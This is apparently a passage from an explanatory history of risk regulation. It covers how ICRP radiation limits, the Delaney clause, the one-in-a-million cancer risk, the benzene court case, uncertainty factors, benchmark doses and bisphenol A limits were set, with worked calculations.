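The answer depends on α. At $30,000 per person-sievert the plant would buy nothing, and at $600,000 it would buy the robot too. ICRP mentioned values that others had published but never recommended one. Roger Clarke, a former chairman of ICRP, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) that this was because the commission thought some parts of the harm were very hard to quantify. By 1990 it had accepted that optimisation could not be purely mathematical. The formula is still useful because it requires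 a regulator to state how much a reduction in risk is worth, which a regulator can leave unstated when the standard is only what is "reasonably" achievable.

Adding up costs and doses can also be unfair. Suppose the cheapest arrangement leaves 99 workers with almost no exposure but exposes one mechanic to 80 mSv a year in the hot area. The total may be low, but the mechanic bears nearly all the risk and receives little of the benefit. ICRP accepted such balancing only if no individual's risk exceeded an acceptable level. The limit therefore overrides the cost rule, and the plant must find another arrangement even if it costs more.

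### Fifty millisieverts and the safe industries

ICRP based the 50 mSv limit on existing practice rather than a new calculation. It observed that its limits had been in use for more than 20 years without evidence that they gave inadequate protection. It then checked whether the risk was acceptable by comparing it with the risk in industries regarded as safe, where accidents and occupational disease killed on average no more than one worker in 10,000 each year.

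A worker who receives the full 50 mSv has, at 0.01 per sievert, an added risk of

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or five in 10,000 for each year of work. That is five times the standard. But where employers followed ICRP's system, the average dose was about 5 mSv, and few workers came near the limit. The average risk was therefore

0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005,

or half of one in 10,000. On this basis ICRP concluded that radiation work was comparable with other safe occupations.

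Clarke points out that this compares two averages and ignores the people most exposed. ICRP argued that the figure for a safe industry is also an average, and that some of its workers run much higher risks than others. It added that few workers who approach the radiation limit in one year do so every year, and that total risk depends on lifetime dose. Both points are fair, but the limit still allowed a worker to receive 50 mSv every year. Over 50 years that would add up to 2.5 Sv, which by ICRP's own risk factor carries a 2.5% chance of a fatal cancer.

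Counting only deaths overstated radiation's harm relative to other industries in some ways and understated it in others. An accidental death at work shortened life by about 30 years and a death from radiation-induced cancer by about 10, because the cancer takes so long to appear. Other industries also injured many workers for each one they killed, whereas radiation at permitted doses caused few injuries. But the calculation left out cancers that patients survive and harm to descendants. In 1980 ICRP gave a combined risk of 0.0165 per sievert for fatal cancer and serious inherited defects in the next two generations. At 5 mSv this comes to 0.8 in 10,000, which was still within the standard but left little room for a higher estimate of cancer risk. ICRP raised its estimate and tightened the limit in 1990.

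The comparison also depended on employers keeping doses far below the legal limit. ICRP recognised that if employers planned work so that many people received nearly 50 mSv, the average risk would rise even though nobody had exceeded the limit. It would accept such a plan only after a careful cost-benefit analysis. It also did not regard the limit as a line between safety and danger. When a worker slightly exceeded it, the main concern was that the employer had lost control of the radiation source.

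ICRP treated the limit for the public in much the same way. It inferred from the risks people accept in everyday life, such as those of public transport, that a yearly risk of between one in a million and one in 100,000 would be acceptable. Dividing the upper figure by a risk of 0.01 per sievert gives 1 mSv a year. ICRP nevertheless kept its existing limit of 5 mSv, which applied to the group likely to receive the highest doses. It expected the average dose across the public to stay below 0.5 mSv, and advised holding anyone with prolonged high exposure to a lifetime total equivalent to 1 mSv a year. It argued that changing the limit would matter less than rigorously keeping all doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). This approach relied heavily on ALARA, which is harder to enforce than a numerical limit. An inspector can quickly compare a worker's dose record with the 50 mSv limit,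 but enforcing ALARA requires judging whether the plant should have done more to reduce doses, such as buying another shield.

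## From 1958: Cancer-causing chemicals, from outright bans to tolerated risks

The US Congress accepted that carcinogens might have no safe dose at about the same time as the radiation committees, but it drew a much stricter conclusion. Its 1958 food law made manufacturers prove an additive safe before selling it, as EXTOXNET's *Food Additive Safety Laws* explains. Under the law's Delaney clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress later put similar clauses into the laws on colour additives and animal drugs. ICRP could weigh a small radiation risk against the benefit of an X-ray, but the FDA could not consider an additive's benefits once it found that the additive caused cancer in rats.

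### Why zero became unworkable

A ban is harder to apply to traces that reach food indirectly than to substances food companies can leave out. Farmers gave cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to make them grow faster, and a little stayed in the meat. In the 1960s Congress allowed carcinogenic animal drugs, provided inspectors found no residue in food.

Joseph Rodricks, an FDA scientist during this period, describes the result in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019). No laboratory method can detect zero, and in practice the smallest amount a method could measure became the legal limit. The FDA could therefore end up allowing more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to measure.

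The limit also fell whenever chemists learned to detect smaller amounts. The FDA regulated aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, the same way, although the Delaney clause did not cover natural contaminants. It cut the limit from 30 to 20 micrograms per kilogram in the early 1970s, but by 1972 laboratories could detect 2. Lowering the limit to that level would have meant destroying a large part of some crops, and the FDA had no estimate of how many cancers that would prevent.

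### A virtually safe dose

Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary advised people not to buy cranberries because some contained traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller. The advice nearly ruined the growers. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), the secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute what amounts of carcinogens were safe, and the institute gave the problem to its statistician Nathan Mantel.

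Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, argued that no experiment could demonstrate absolute safety, so someone had to define a risk small enough to ignore. They suggested one in 100 million and called it "virtual safety". Demonstrating a risk that low directly would take about 460 million tumour-free mice, so they extrapolated to lower doses from an experiment of ordinary size.

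Suppose none of 100 mice develops a tumour. At 99% confidence, the true risk could be as high as 4.5%. Mantel and Bryan assumed that risk falls along the tail of a bell curve, by one standard deviation for every tenfold cut in dose. A risk of 4.5% lies about 1.7 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of one in 100 million lies 5.6 below. The difference is about 3.9, so the dose has to fall by a factor of about 10^3.9, or roughly 8,300. If 10 of the 100 mice had tumours, the factor would be 55,000. With 1,000 tumour-free mice it would be only 1,000, which gave manufacturers a reason to run large tests, whereas the NOAEL had given them a reason to run small ones.

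Mantel and Bryan chose a shallower slope than most they had seen so that their method would err towards caution. Crump, Hoel and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Carcinogenic Processes* (1976) that if a chemical adds to a cancer process already under way, small doses add risk in proportion to dose. ICRP applied the same reasoning to small doses on top of natural radiation. The tail of a bell curve drops faster than a straight line, so by this argument Mantel and Bryan's method could understate the risk of very small doses. The FDA switched to the linear model that radiation bodies already used.

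Even straight-line extrapolation, which assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, can understate the risk of small doses. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, gave mice single large doses of a carcinogen and then a substance that promotes tumours. Cutting the dose thirtyfold reduced the effect only threefold. A straight line extended from the larger doses would have understated the risk of very small doses by a factor of ten or more.

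### From a tumour rate to a permitted dose

*Carcinogenic risk of food additive AF-2 banned in Japan* gives figures that show how the linear method works. Researchers fed mice a preservative called AF-2. Stomach growths appeared in 12.1% of the mice whose feed contained 0.05% AF-2, or 500 mg per kilogram, and in none of those that received no AF-2. The slope of the line is

k = 0.121 / 500 = 0.000242 per mg/kg of feed.

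For a lifetime risk of one in a million, the permitted concentration is

d = 0.000001 / 0.000242 = 0.0041 mg/kg of feed,

or about 121,000 times less than the mice ate. If a mouse eats 15% of its weight a day, this equals 0.00062 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 0.037 mg a day for a person weighing 60 kg. An agency would normally start from an upper confidence limit on the 12.1%, which would make the permitted dose smaller still.

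On Mantel and Bryan's curve, cutting the risk from the same 12.1% to one in a million requires a dose only about 3,800 times lower, and cutting it to one in 100 million requires a dose about 28,000 times lower. Switching from their method at one in 100 million to a straight line at one in a million therefore makes the permitted dose of AF-2 more than four times smaller, even though the allowed risk is a hundred times higher.

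European regulators often avoid stating a risk. *Mode of action-based risk assessment of genotoxic carcinogens* describes their method for chemicals that damage DNA. They estimate the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals and take the lower confidence limit of that estimate. They see little cause for concern if people consume at least 10,000 times less than that limit. If risk falls in proportion to dose, this margin corresponds to a risk of one in 100,000.

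### One in a million

In 1973 the FDA proposed limiting the risk from animal drugs to Mantel and Bryan's one in 100 million, and in 1977 it settled on one in a million. A company that wanted to sell a carcinogenic drug for livestock now had to supply a test sensitive enough to detect the residue that carried this risk. Previously, the sensitivity of the test had determined how much risk people ran. In 1979 the FDA ended the use of DES in livestock, partly because residues in meat exceeded the new level.

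When Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked federal and state agencies in 1991 where the one-in-a-million risk level came from, none could document its origin. Mantel said of the original figure, one in 100 million, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The FDA had asked for public comment on its proposal and received two replies. The agency described one in a million as "essentially zero" and would not look further at risks below that level, but it said this was not a definition of acceptable risk. Other agencies nevertheless adopted the figure as a target, particularly for cleaning up hazardous waste. Kelly cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators had in practice tolerated risks of roughly one in 10,000.

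Kelly is right that nobody derived the one-in-a-million figure, but the same would be true of any other cut-off, and a stated risk can at least be examined. If all 220 million or so Americans alive in 1977 had consumed the permitted dose throughout their lives, the linear model would predict 220 extra cancers, or about three a year. At a risk of one in 10,000, it would predict 22,000. For a waste site with 5,000 neighbours, a one-in-a-million risk means 0.005 cancers, and spending millions of dollars to reach that level is much harder to defend. Kelly's objection is strongest for such sites, because the agencies had borrowed a number chosen for the national meat supply.

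### The benzene case

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits for American workplaces, did not want to estimate risks. Its 1970 law required it to ensure "to the extent feasible" that no worker's health suffered materially, even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise. It then set the lowest limit that was technically possible and that the affected industries could afford. Rodricks recalls that OSHA's head, Eula Bingham, feared that other agencies' work on risk assessment would undermine this policy.

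Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol. OSHA limited it to 10 parts per million of air (ppm) in 1971, when the concern was blood disorders. By 1976 its research arm considered it proved that benzene caused leukaemia, though the known cases had involved high exposures. In February 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm. It had invited comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible level, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

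The evidence of leukaemia at or below 10 ppm was thin. The Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980) describes a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers. Three had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 0.2, and none seemed to have been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But they had probably worked with other carcinogens too, and Dow had found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures. An industry witness calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among some 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected this figure but said it could not construct a dose-response curve of its own. It estimated that the limit would cost $266 million in equipment, about $200 million in the first year's operation and $34 million a year after that.

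In July 1980 the court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, and that before lowering a limit OSHA must show that workers more likely than not face a "significant risk" at the existing one. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

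Stevens also pointed out that OSHA had not followed its own reasoning. If only zero was safe, it should have set each industry's limit as close to zero as that industry could manage. Instead it had set one limit for all of them, partly for convenience, and had exempted petrol stations, where over 795,000 people worked. Marshall, dissenting for four justices in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, accused the majority of ignoring the plain meaning of the law. The law's wording partly supports this view, because it includes the phrase "no employee" and refers to feasibility but never to significant risk.

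The ruling did not require OSHA to prove where harm begins or to wait for deaths. Stevens allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA could therefore assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, but it had to use that assumption to calculate the risk and then argue that the risk was significant.

*Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment*, published in April 1987, provided better data. It estimated each worker's total exposure in ppm-years, the concentration multiplied by the years spent breathing it. Leukaemia deaths were 109% of the expected number below 40 ppm-years, and 322%, 1,186% and 6,637% in the next three bands. A worker who spent 45 years at the old limit of 10 ppm would accumulate 450 ppm-years, enough for the highest band, compared with 45 ppm-years at 1 ppm.

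That September, in *Benzene* (1987), OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit it had chosen in 1978. It now had a risk estimate, which gave it the legal right to act. Even at 1 ppm, the estimate predicted 10 deaths for every 1,000 workers, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016). This is ten times the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might find significant, and 10,000 times the FDA's one in a million. OSHA went no lower because it still set the limit by feasibility. The 1 ppm limit remains in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

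The nine years of delay probably led to deaths. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the dose-response curve was still very uncertain.

### Who has to prove what

Under the 1958 food law, a company could not sell an additive without evidence about it. The workplace law also dealt with carcinogens, but as the court read it, the agency needed evidence about low exposures before it could tighten its limit. A lack of evidence therefore favoured employers under the workplace law, whereas it favoured the regulator under the food law.

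OSHA learned to meet its burden of proof. After the benzene ruling, industry representatives asked a court to set aside OSHA's arsenic limit, for which the agency had not estimated the risk at low exposures. OSHA agreed to reconsider the limit and estimate the risk, but asked that the limit stay in force meanwhile because measured data already showed an excess risk of cancer (OSHA, 1983). When it tightened the limit for a form of chromium, OSHA (2006) calculated that five years of exposure at a level below the old limit would cause between 2 and 12 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. It then compared the risks from chromium with the risks of other occupations, much as ICRP had done for radiation. This approach works when researchers have already studied many exposed people. For a new hazard, the burden of proof can delay a limit until enough people have been harmed to estimate the risk,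 unless animal tests can provide the estimate.

### Red No. 3 and formaldehyde

Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in 1996 but left the clause in place for food and colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited the clause in withdrawing approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye in sweets and some medicines. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The FDA said that the hormonal mechanism behind these tumours does not occur in people, who also consume far less of the dye, but the clause did not allow it to consider either fact. The FDA had some freedom over timing. It ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of the rat tumours, but acted on food only after campaign groups petitioned it in 2022. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply.

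The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reconsidered whether formaldehyde, a gas given off by some wood products and glues, has a threshold for cancer. In 2024 its scientists used a straight-line model in which lifetime cancer risk rises by 11 in a million for each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of air. In that model, the risk reaches one in a million at about 0.09 micrograms per cubic metre, far below the level in an ordinary home. In December 2025 the EPA proposed to abandon the model and rely on 0.3 ppm, a level based on irritation of the eyes and airways, to protect against cancer as well. At that level, about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, the 2024 model gives a lifetime cancer risk of about 4 in 1,000.

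The case for a threshold is stronger for formaldehyde than for most carcinogens, partly because the body produces the gas naturally. Rats breathing 2 ppm developed no nasal tumours, while nearly half of those breathing about 15 ppm did, apparently because the gas injured the lining of the nose and the cells multiplied to repair it. A limit that prevents irritation should prevent that injury too. But the 2024 assessment also concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia in people, which damage to the nose does not explain.

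## From 1983: Testing and refining the hundredfold factor

For harms other than cancer, such as liver damage or birth defects, regulators continued to assume that a threshold existed and to divide a NOAEL by 100. In 1983 Dourson and Stara, two EPA scientists, collected the data on each factor of ten and concluded that the factors were less arbitrary than people commonly believed.

### Four factors of ten

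To estimate differences between people, they relied mainly on rats, using 490 measurements of how steeply deaths rise with the dose of a chemical. In 92% of cases, a tenfold cut in the dose that killed half the rats would have reduced deaths to about one in 1,000 or fewer. On average, a 2.4-fold cut was enough. But laboratory rats resemble one another far more than people do, so these figures probably understate how much people vary.

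Small animals usually tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram than large ones. If all species are equally sensitive per unit of body surface, the factor for converting an animal's dose per kilogram to that of a 70 kg person is the cube root of 70/w, where w is the animal's weight in kilograms. That gives about 6 for a rat and 13 for a mouse. Direct comparisons varied much more. For a group of poisonous metals, people were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats, with an average of 12. A factor of ten was therefore close to typical for these metals but far below the highest ratio.

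By then agencies were dividing by a third factor of ten if a laboratory had dosed its animals for only about three months, and by up to another ten if even the lowest dose had harmed them. In 52 comparisons of short studies with two-year ones, the longer study lowered the dose by less than a factor of ten in 96% of cases, and usually by a factor of two or less. The lowest harmful dose was never more than ten times the highest harmless one. This last result is weaker than it looks because the gap depends on which doses the experimenters chose, as EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) points out.

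### The reference dose

The EPA replaced the acceptable daily intake with a "reference dose". EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains that the words "acceptable" and "safety" had suggested a sharp line between safe and unsafe doses, which most toxicologists did not believe in. The formula is

reference dose = NOAEL / (UF × MF),

where UF is the product of the uncertainty factors and MF is a modifying factor that assessors choose by judgement. In the agency's example, 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day does rats no harm in a 90-day study. Three factors of ten make 1,000. Because the study used an unusually large 250 animals per dose, the assessors apply a modifying factor of 0.8, and the reference dose is 5/800, or about 0.006 mg.

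The EPA described such a figure as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten and warned against treating every dose below it as free of risk. American agencies typically treat those doses as risk-free anyway, according to *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*.

Assessors also came to add a factor for missing studies. They often use 3 if either a birth-defect study or a two-generation fertility study is missing, and 10 if both are. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. The EPA's 2002 review said that a chemical needing all five probably had too little data to support a limit. It recommended capping the combined factor at 3,000 and dropping the modifying factor.

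### Splitting each ten in two

In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed dividing each factor of ten into two parts, one for how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, and one for how sensitive the tissues are to whatever reaches them. He split the factor for differences between animals and people into 4.0 × 2.5. A WHO programme adopted that split in 1994 and divided the factor for human variation evenly, into about 3.2 × 3.2.

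An assessor who has data on one part can use those data and keep the standard value for the other. If people clear a chemical from the body half as fast as rats do, the total factor becomes 2 × 2.5 × 10 = 50. If they clear it a tenth as fast, it becomes 250.

Martin and colleagues point out that Renwick chose parts that multiply back to 100, so that nobody would have to reassess every chemical. His own limited data would have justified a factor of ten for species differences in absorption and excretion alone. Later researchers found that rats cleared drugs and other substances broken down by one common liver enzyme 6.2 times as fast as people on average, compared with the 4.0 that Renwick had allowed.

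### An extra ten for children

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause, also added a safety factor for children. In 1993, a National Academy of Sciences report had recommended that regulators consider an extra factor of up to ten for harm after birth and for incomplete tests. Congress made ten the default, and the EPA may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children.

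The agency's early decisions changed quickly. EPA (1998) describes a pesticide that the agency refused to allow on cotton in 1997, when it kept the full factor partly because it was unsure how much of the chemical people ate. A year later it had better exposure data, and outside experts had advised that children's sensitivity did not call for an extra factor. The agency approved the use and reduced the factor to three, which it kept to allow for flaws in the studies. It dropped the factor for another pesticide because the set of tests was complete, then restored it seven months later because those same tests showed that the young were more sensitive.

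Naidenko (2020) reviewed 59 later EPA assessments for the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*. Excluding organophosphates, a family of insecticides that attack the nervous system, the EPA had applied an extra factor in only 5 of 41 assessments of long-term exposure through food. The EPA's 2002 review had argued that the existing factors for human variation and missing data, properly applied, would cover children in most cases. It is reasonable not to count the same unknown twice, but as a result the EPA usually omitted the extra factor, though the law allowed this only as an exception.

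The evidence on children is mixed. Martin and colleagues report that the standard allowance for differences in absorption and excretion is too small for about 30% of chemicals in the first two months of life, but that children in general are not consistently more sensitive than adults.

### Why a small study makes a chemical look safer

The NOAEL can give small studies a large advantage. Suppose a chemical harms 2% of rats at 20 mg per kilogram a day, 20% at 200 mg and 60% at 600 mg, and the harm never occurs without it. Two laboratories test it, one with 10 rats per dose and the other with 50, and both get about the expected results.

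| | 10 rats per dose | 50 rats per dose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmed at 20 mg | 0 | 1 |
| Harmed at 200 mg | 2 | 10 |
| Harmed at 600 mg | 6 | 30 |
| NOAEL | 200 mg | 20 mg |
| Lower limit of the benchmark dose | 74 mg | 85 mg |

In the small study, two of the ten exposed rats got sick and none of the unexposed rats did. If the chemical did nothing, both sick rats would still fall in the exposed group 24% of the time. The difference is not significant, so 200 mg becomes the NOAEL even though it harms one rat in five. In the large study, ten exposed rats got sick and no unexposed rats did. The probability of that would be below one in 1,000 if the chemical did nothing, so the NOAEL drops to 20 mg. Dividing by 100 gives a limit of 2 mg from the small study and 0.2 mg from the large one, so a company that pays for the better evidence gets a limit ten times stricter.

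In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a method that avoids this. The assessor first picks a level of harm, often an extra 10% of animals affected, then fits a curve to all the results and reads off the dose that causes that much harm, called the benchmark dose. The assessor derives the limit from the lower end of that dose's confidence interval. Here a straight line through zero gives a benchmark dose of about 100 mg in both studies. The lower 95% confidence bound is higher in the large study because its estimate is more precise, so more careful testing leads to a slightly looser limit.

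A benchmark dose is explicitly a dose that does some harm. The panel for the EPA's 2002 review discussed whether assessors should add another factor for that reason, but could not agree.

### Multiplying worst cases

Some toxicologists think the usual factors are too cautious because assessors multiply one worst case by another. Suppose an assessor uses four factors of ten, each large enough for 95% of chemicals, while a typical chemical needs only √10, or about 3.2, for each factor. As exponents of ten, the typical value is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.

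For four factors the typical values add up to 4 × 0.5 = 2. The extra amounts do not add up in the same way, because few chemicals are extreme in all four respects at once. If the factors are independent and follow a bell curve on this scale, the extra amounts combine as √4 × 0.5 = 1. The total factor that is large enough for 95% of chemicals is therefore

10^(2 + 1) = 1,000.

Multiplying the four factors of 10 gives 10,000, which would be too small for only about one chemical in 2,000. Multiplying just two factors overstates the total needed by less. A total of 51 would be enough for 95% of chemicals, and the usual 100 for 99%.

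The calculation assumes that how sensitive people are to a chemical is independent of how much their sensitivity to it varies. If sensitivity varies most for the chemicals to which people are unusually sensitive, the worst cases coincide more often and the overstatement is smaller.

### The WHO's probabilistic method

The WHO has developed a method for doing this calculation for individual chemicals. Chiu and Slob (2015) set out the theory behind it in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*. Regulators first specify how large an effect they want to prevent, what share of people may still suffer it, and how confident they want to be. Assessors then replace the benchmark dose and each fixed factor with a range of values and their probabilities. Combining these gives a range for the dose that meets the goal, and the limit is usually its lower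 end. In Chiu and Slob's examples, the 90% confidence interval for the dose affecting 1% of people spanned a factor of 40 to 60, an uncertainty that a single reference dose does not show.

*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* applies the WHO's spreadsheet to HFPO-DA, a persistent chemical that manufacturers use to make non-stick coatings. The benchmark dose for damage to the testes lay between 0.20 and 0.53 mg per kilogram a day. The adjustment for body size lay between 8 and 15, that for other species differences between 0.33 and 3, and that for human variation between 2.2 and 42. Taking the most cautious end of every range would give

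0.20 / (15 × 3 × 42) = 0.0001 mg.

The spreadsheet gave 0.0005 mg, five times higher. But conventional fixed factors had given 0.001 mg, so they were the less cautious method in this case.

The choice of method mattered much less than the choice of effect. In 2021 the EPA had set a reference dose of 0.000003 mg for the same chemical, starting from liver damage in mice and dividing by the maximum factor of 3,000. That dose is more than 300 times lower than the fixed-factor result for the testes.

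The EPA has not adopted a probabilistic method as its standard, but researchers now apply the approach on a large scale. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* draws on probabilistic limits for thousands of substances. Each limit is a dose that, with 95% confidence, would affect no more than 1% of people. If all 100 million people in a country received that dose, up to a million could be affected, though perhaps only mildly. The older method does not require regulators to state such a number.

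### How many people the usual limits protect

No law defines the share of people that a limit for a non-cancer harm must protect. Some researchers have proposed that fewer than one person in 100,000 should suffer even a minimal effect. Martin and colleagues gathered estimates of the share of people protected by the factor of ten for human variation, and all of them fell short of this target.

Renwick and a colleague calculated that 162 healthy adults in a million would be more than ten times as sensitive as the typical person, which may be too low. They had also estimated that about 9,000 in a million exceed the factor of 3.2 for absorption and excretion, and nearly 19,000 exceed the factor of 3.2 for tissue sensitivity. Multiplying those two shares gives roughly their result, but it counts only people who exceed both factors. It leaves out someone who is eight times the norm on one and twice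 the norm on the other, and so sixteen times as sensitive overall. Combining the full range of variation in both gives about 900 people in a million who exceed the factor of ten.

Other researchers started from a dose that affects 5% of people and divided it by ten. For half of the chemicals in their database, at least 8 people in 100,000 would still react. For 95% of the chemicals, the figure would be no higher than about 2 in 1,000. All these estimates leave out the sick and the very young. People with an inherited weakness in one liver enzyme may need a factor as high as 52 for drugs that the enzyme breaks down.

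Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that the hundredfold factor is over-cautious. They calculate that 100 is too small for 15–20% of chemicals when the starting point is a study in rats, and their figures imply that covering 95% of chemicals would take a factor of about 330. Their evidence also has weaknesses, because the comparison between species relies on cancer drugs, which doctors usually inject into very ill patients. They accept that nobody can tell whether such data make the factors look too small or too large.

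Each side has a point about a different factor. The multiplication argument holds only if each factor of ten is close to a worst case. That seems true of the factor for short studies, where the usual gap is about two, but not of the factor for species, where ten is not far above the typical value for rodents. A limit set by dividing by 1,000 or 3,000 is therefore more likely to be over-cautious than one set by dividing by 100.

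The consensus statement *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* proposes abandoning the reference dose. Its signatories want regulators to presume some risk at low doses, unless data show a threshold for everyone exposed, and to base limits on a stated level of risk. Regulators would then treat harms other than cancer much as American agencies have treated cancer.

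### Bisphenol A

Even with better statistics, a regulator still has to decide which change in the body counts as harm. Bisphenol A is used in hard plastics and in the coatings inside food cans. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a temporary tolerable intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. EFSA started from kidney changes in mice, converted the benchmark dose to a human equivalent of 609 micrograms, and divided by 150.

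In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms. It based the new limit on a rise in the share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in mice. The dose linked to this effect was equivalent to 8.2 nanograms in humans. EFSA divided that by 50 (2.5 for tissue sensitivity × 10 for human variation × 2 in case other effects began at still lower doses). This uncertainty factor was a third of the previous one, so the whole reduction came from the starting dose, which was about 74,000 times lower than before. Average consumers in every age group were taking in at least a hundred times the new limit.

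Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment rejected the figure. It doubted that more Th17 cells would make anyone ill, or that the finding in mice applied to people. EFSA replied that these cells take part in allergic inflammation and autoimmune disease, and that a limit should prevent the early steps as well as the illness. The German institute set its own limit of 200 nanograms, based on damage to sperm in rodents. This was 1,000 times EFSA's figure and a twentieth of the 2015 limit. The European Commission followed EFSA and in December 2024 banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

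## 1986–1991: Revised bomb-survivor risks and lower dose limits

In 1977 ICRP estimated the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. By 1990 it had raised the figure to 4% for workers and lowered their limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The evidence came mainly from survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Japan.

### The Life Span Study

Researchers in the Life Span Study have followed deaths among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. The *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991), usually called Publication 60, relied on this study more than on any other source. The study covered more than 90,000 people of both sexes and all ages, 76,000 of whom had up-to-date dose estimates. The radiation had reached their whole bodies, in doses from almost nothing to about 6 gray (Gy). The gray measures the energy that radiation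 deposits in tissue, and for gamma rays one gray equals one sievert.

Researchers compare the cancer death rate at each dose with the rate among survivors who received almost no radiation. By 1985, 5,936 of the 76,000 survivors had died of cancer. In *Risk Estimates for Carcinogenic Effects of Radiation*, a paper for an ICRP task group, Upton attributes about 340 of these deaths to radiation.

To get a risk per unit of dose, researchers divide the excess deaths by the group's total exposure in person-year-gray. Ten people who each received 0.5 Gy and lived another 20 years contribute 10 × 0.5 × 20 = 100 person-year-gray. Upton gives 13.1 excess deaths per 10,000 person-year-gray, which implies a total exposure of about 260,000:

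340 / 260,000 = 0.0013 deaths per person per year for each gray.

If that added rate stayed the same for 35 years, a dose of 1 Gy would kill about 4.6% of the people who received it. But about three-fifths of the survivors were still alive, including many exposed as children, so researchers had to project the lifetime risk.

### Why the estimate rose

The bombs released both gamma rays and neutrons, and neutrons do more damage for the same energy. Under a 1965 system for estimating survivors' doses, neutrons made up an important part of the dose at Hiroshima. In 1986 American and Japanese physicists replaced that system with DS86, in which neutrons contributed little to the dose at Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

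Lowering the neutron estimate raised the risk per sievert, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group received 1 Gy of gamma rays and, by the old estimate, 0.1 Gy of neutrons. If neutrons count ten times as much as gamma rays, the total is 2 Sv. If 10% of the group die of radiation-induced cancer, the risk is 5% per sievert. Without the neutrons, the same deaths follow from 1 Sv, so the risk is 10% per sievert. ICRP put the real increase at between one and two times, depending on the organ and the weight given to neutrons. After the revision, the survivors could also no longer provide evidence on how much cancer neutrons cause.

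The estimated number of excess cancer deaths also rose, from 205 by 1975 to 340 by 1985. Leukaemia deaths increased only from 70 to 80, while deaths from other cancers increased from 135 to 260. Radiation-induced leukaemia peaks within about a decade, but most other cancers take at least ten years to appear and then become more frequent with age. The 1977 estimates were made too early to include most of these cancers.

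These later cancers also changed how researchers projected the risk. In the additive model, radiation adds a constant number of deaths a year once a minimum delay has passed. In the multiplicative model, it raises the normal cancer death rate by a constant percentage:

additive: added death rate = A

multiplicative: added death rate = M × q(a),

where q(a) is the normal cancer death rate at age a, and A and M depend on the dose and the age at exposure. Suppose cancer normally kills one person in 1,000 a year at age 50 and ten in 1,000 at age 75, and a dose of 1 Gy raises the rate by 41%, the average that Upton reports for cancers other than leukaemia. The multiplicative model adds 0.41 deaths per 1,000 at 50 and 4.1 at 75. An additive model that fits the data at 50 still adds only 0.41 at 75.

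The multiplicative model fitted survivors who were aged 10 to 19 in 1945 well. In their thirties, forties and fifties, a dose of 1 Gy multiplied their death rate from cancers other than leukaemia by 1.66, 1.59 and 1.68. Between their thirties and fifties, their excess deaths rose from 2 to 14 per 10,000 person-year-gray. The model fitted less well for those exposed before age ten, whose relative risk fell from 5.9 in their twenties to 1.9 in their forties.

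Other evidence suggested that the excess might eventually fade. Doctors in Britain had treated 14,106 patients with X-rays for a disease of the spine. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia and colon cancer were 38% above the expected number between 5 and 25 years after treatment, but only 7% above it after that. If the same happened to the Japanese survivors, assuming a constant percentage increase would overstate their lifetime risk. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences allowed for some fading and still estimated the lifetime risk at about 9% per sievert.

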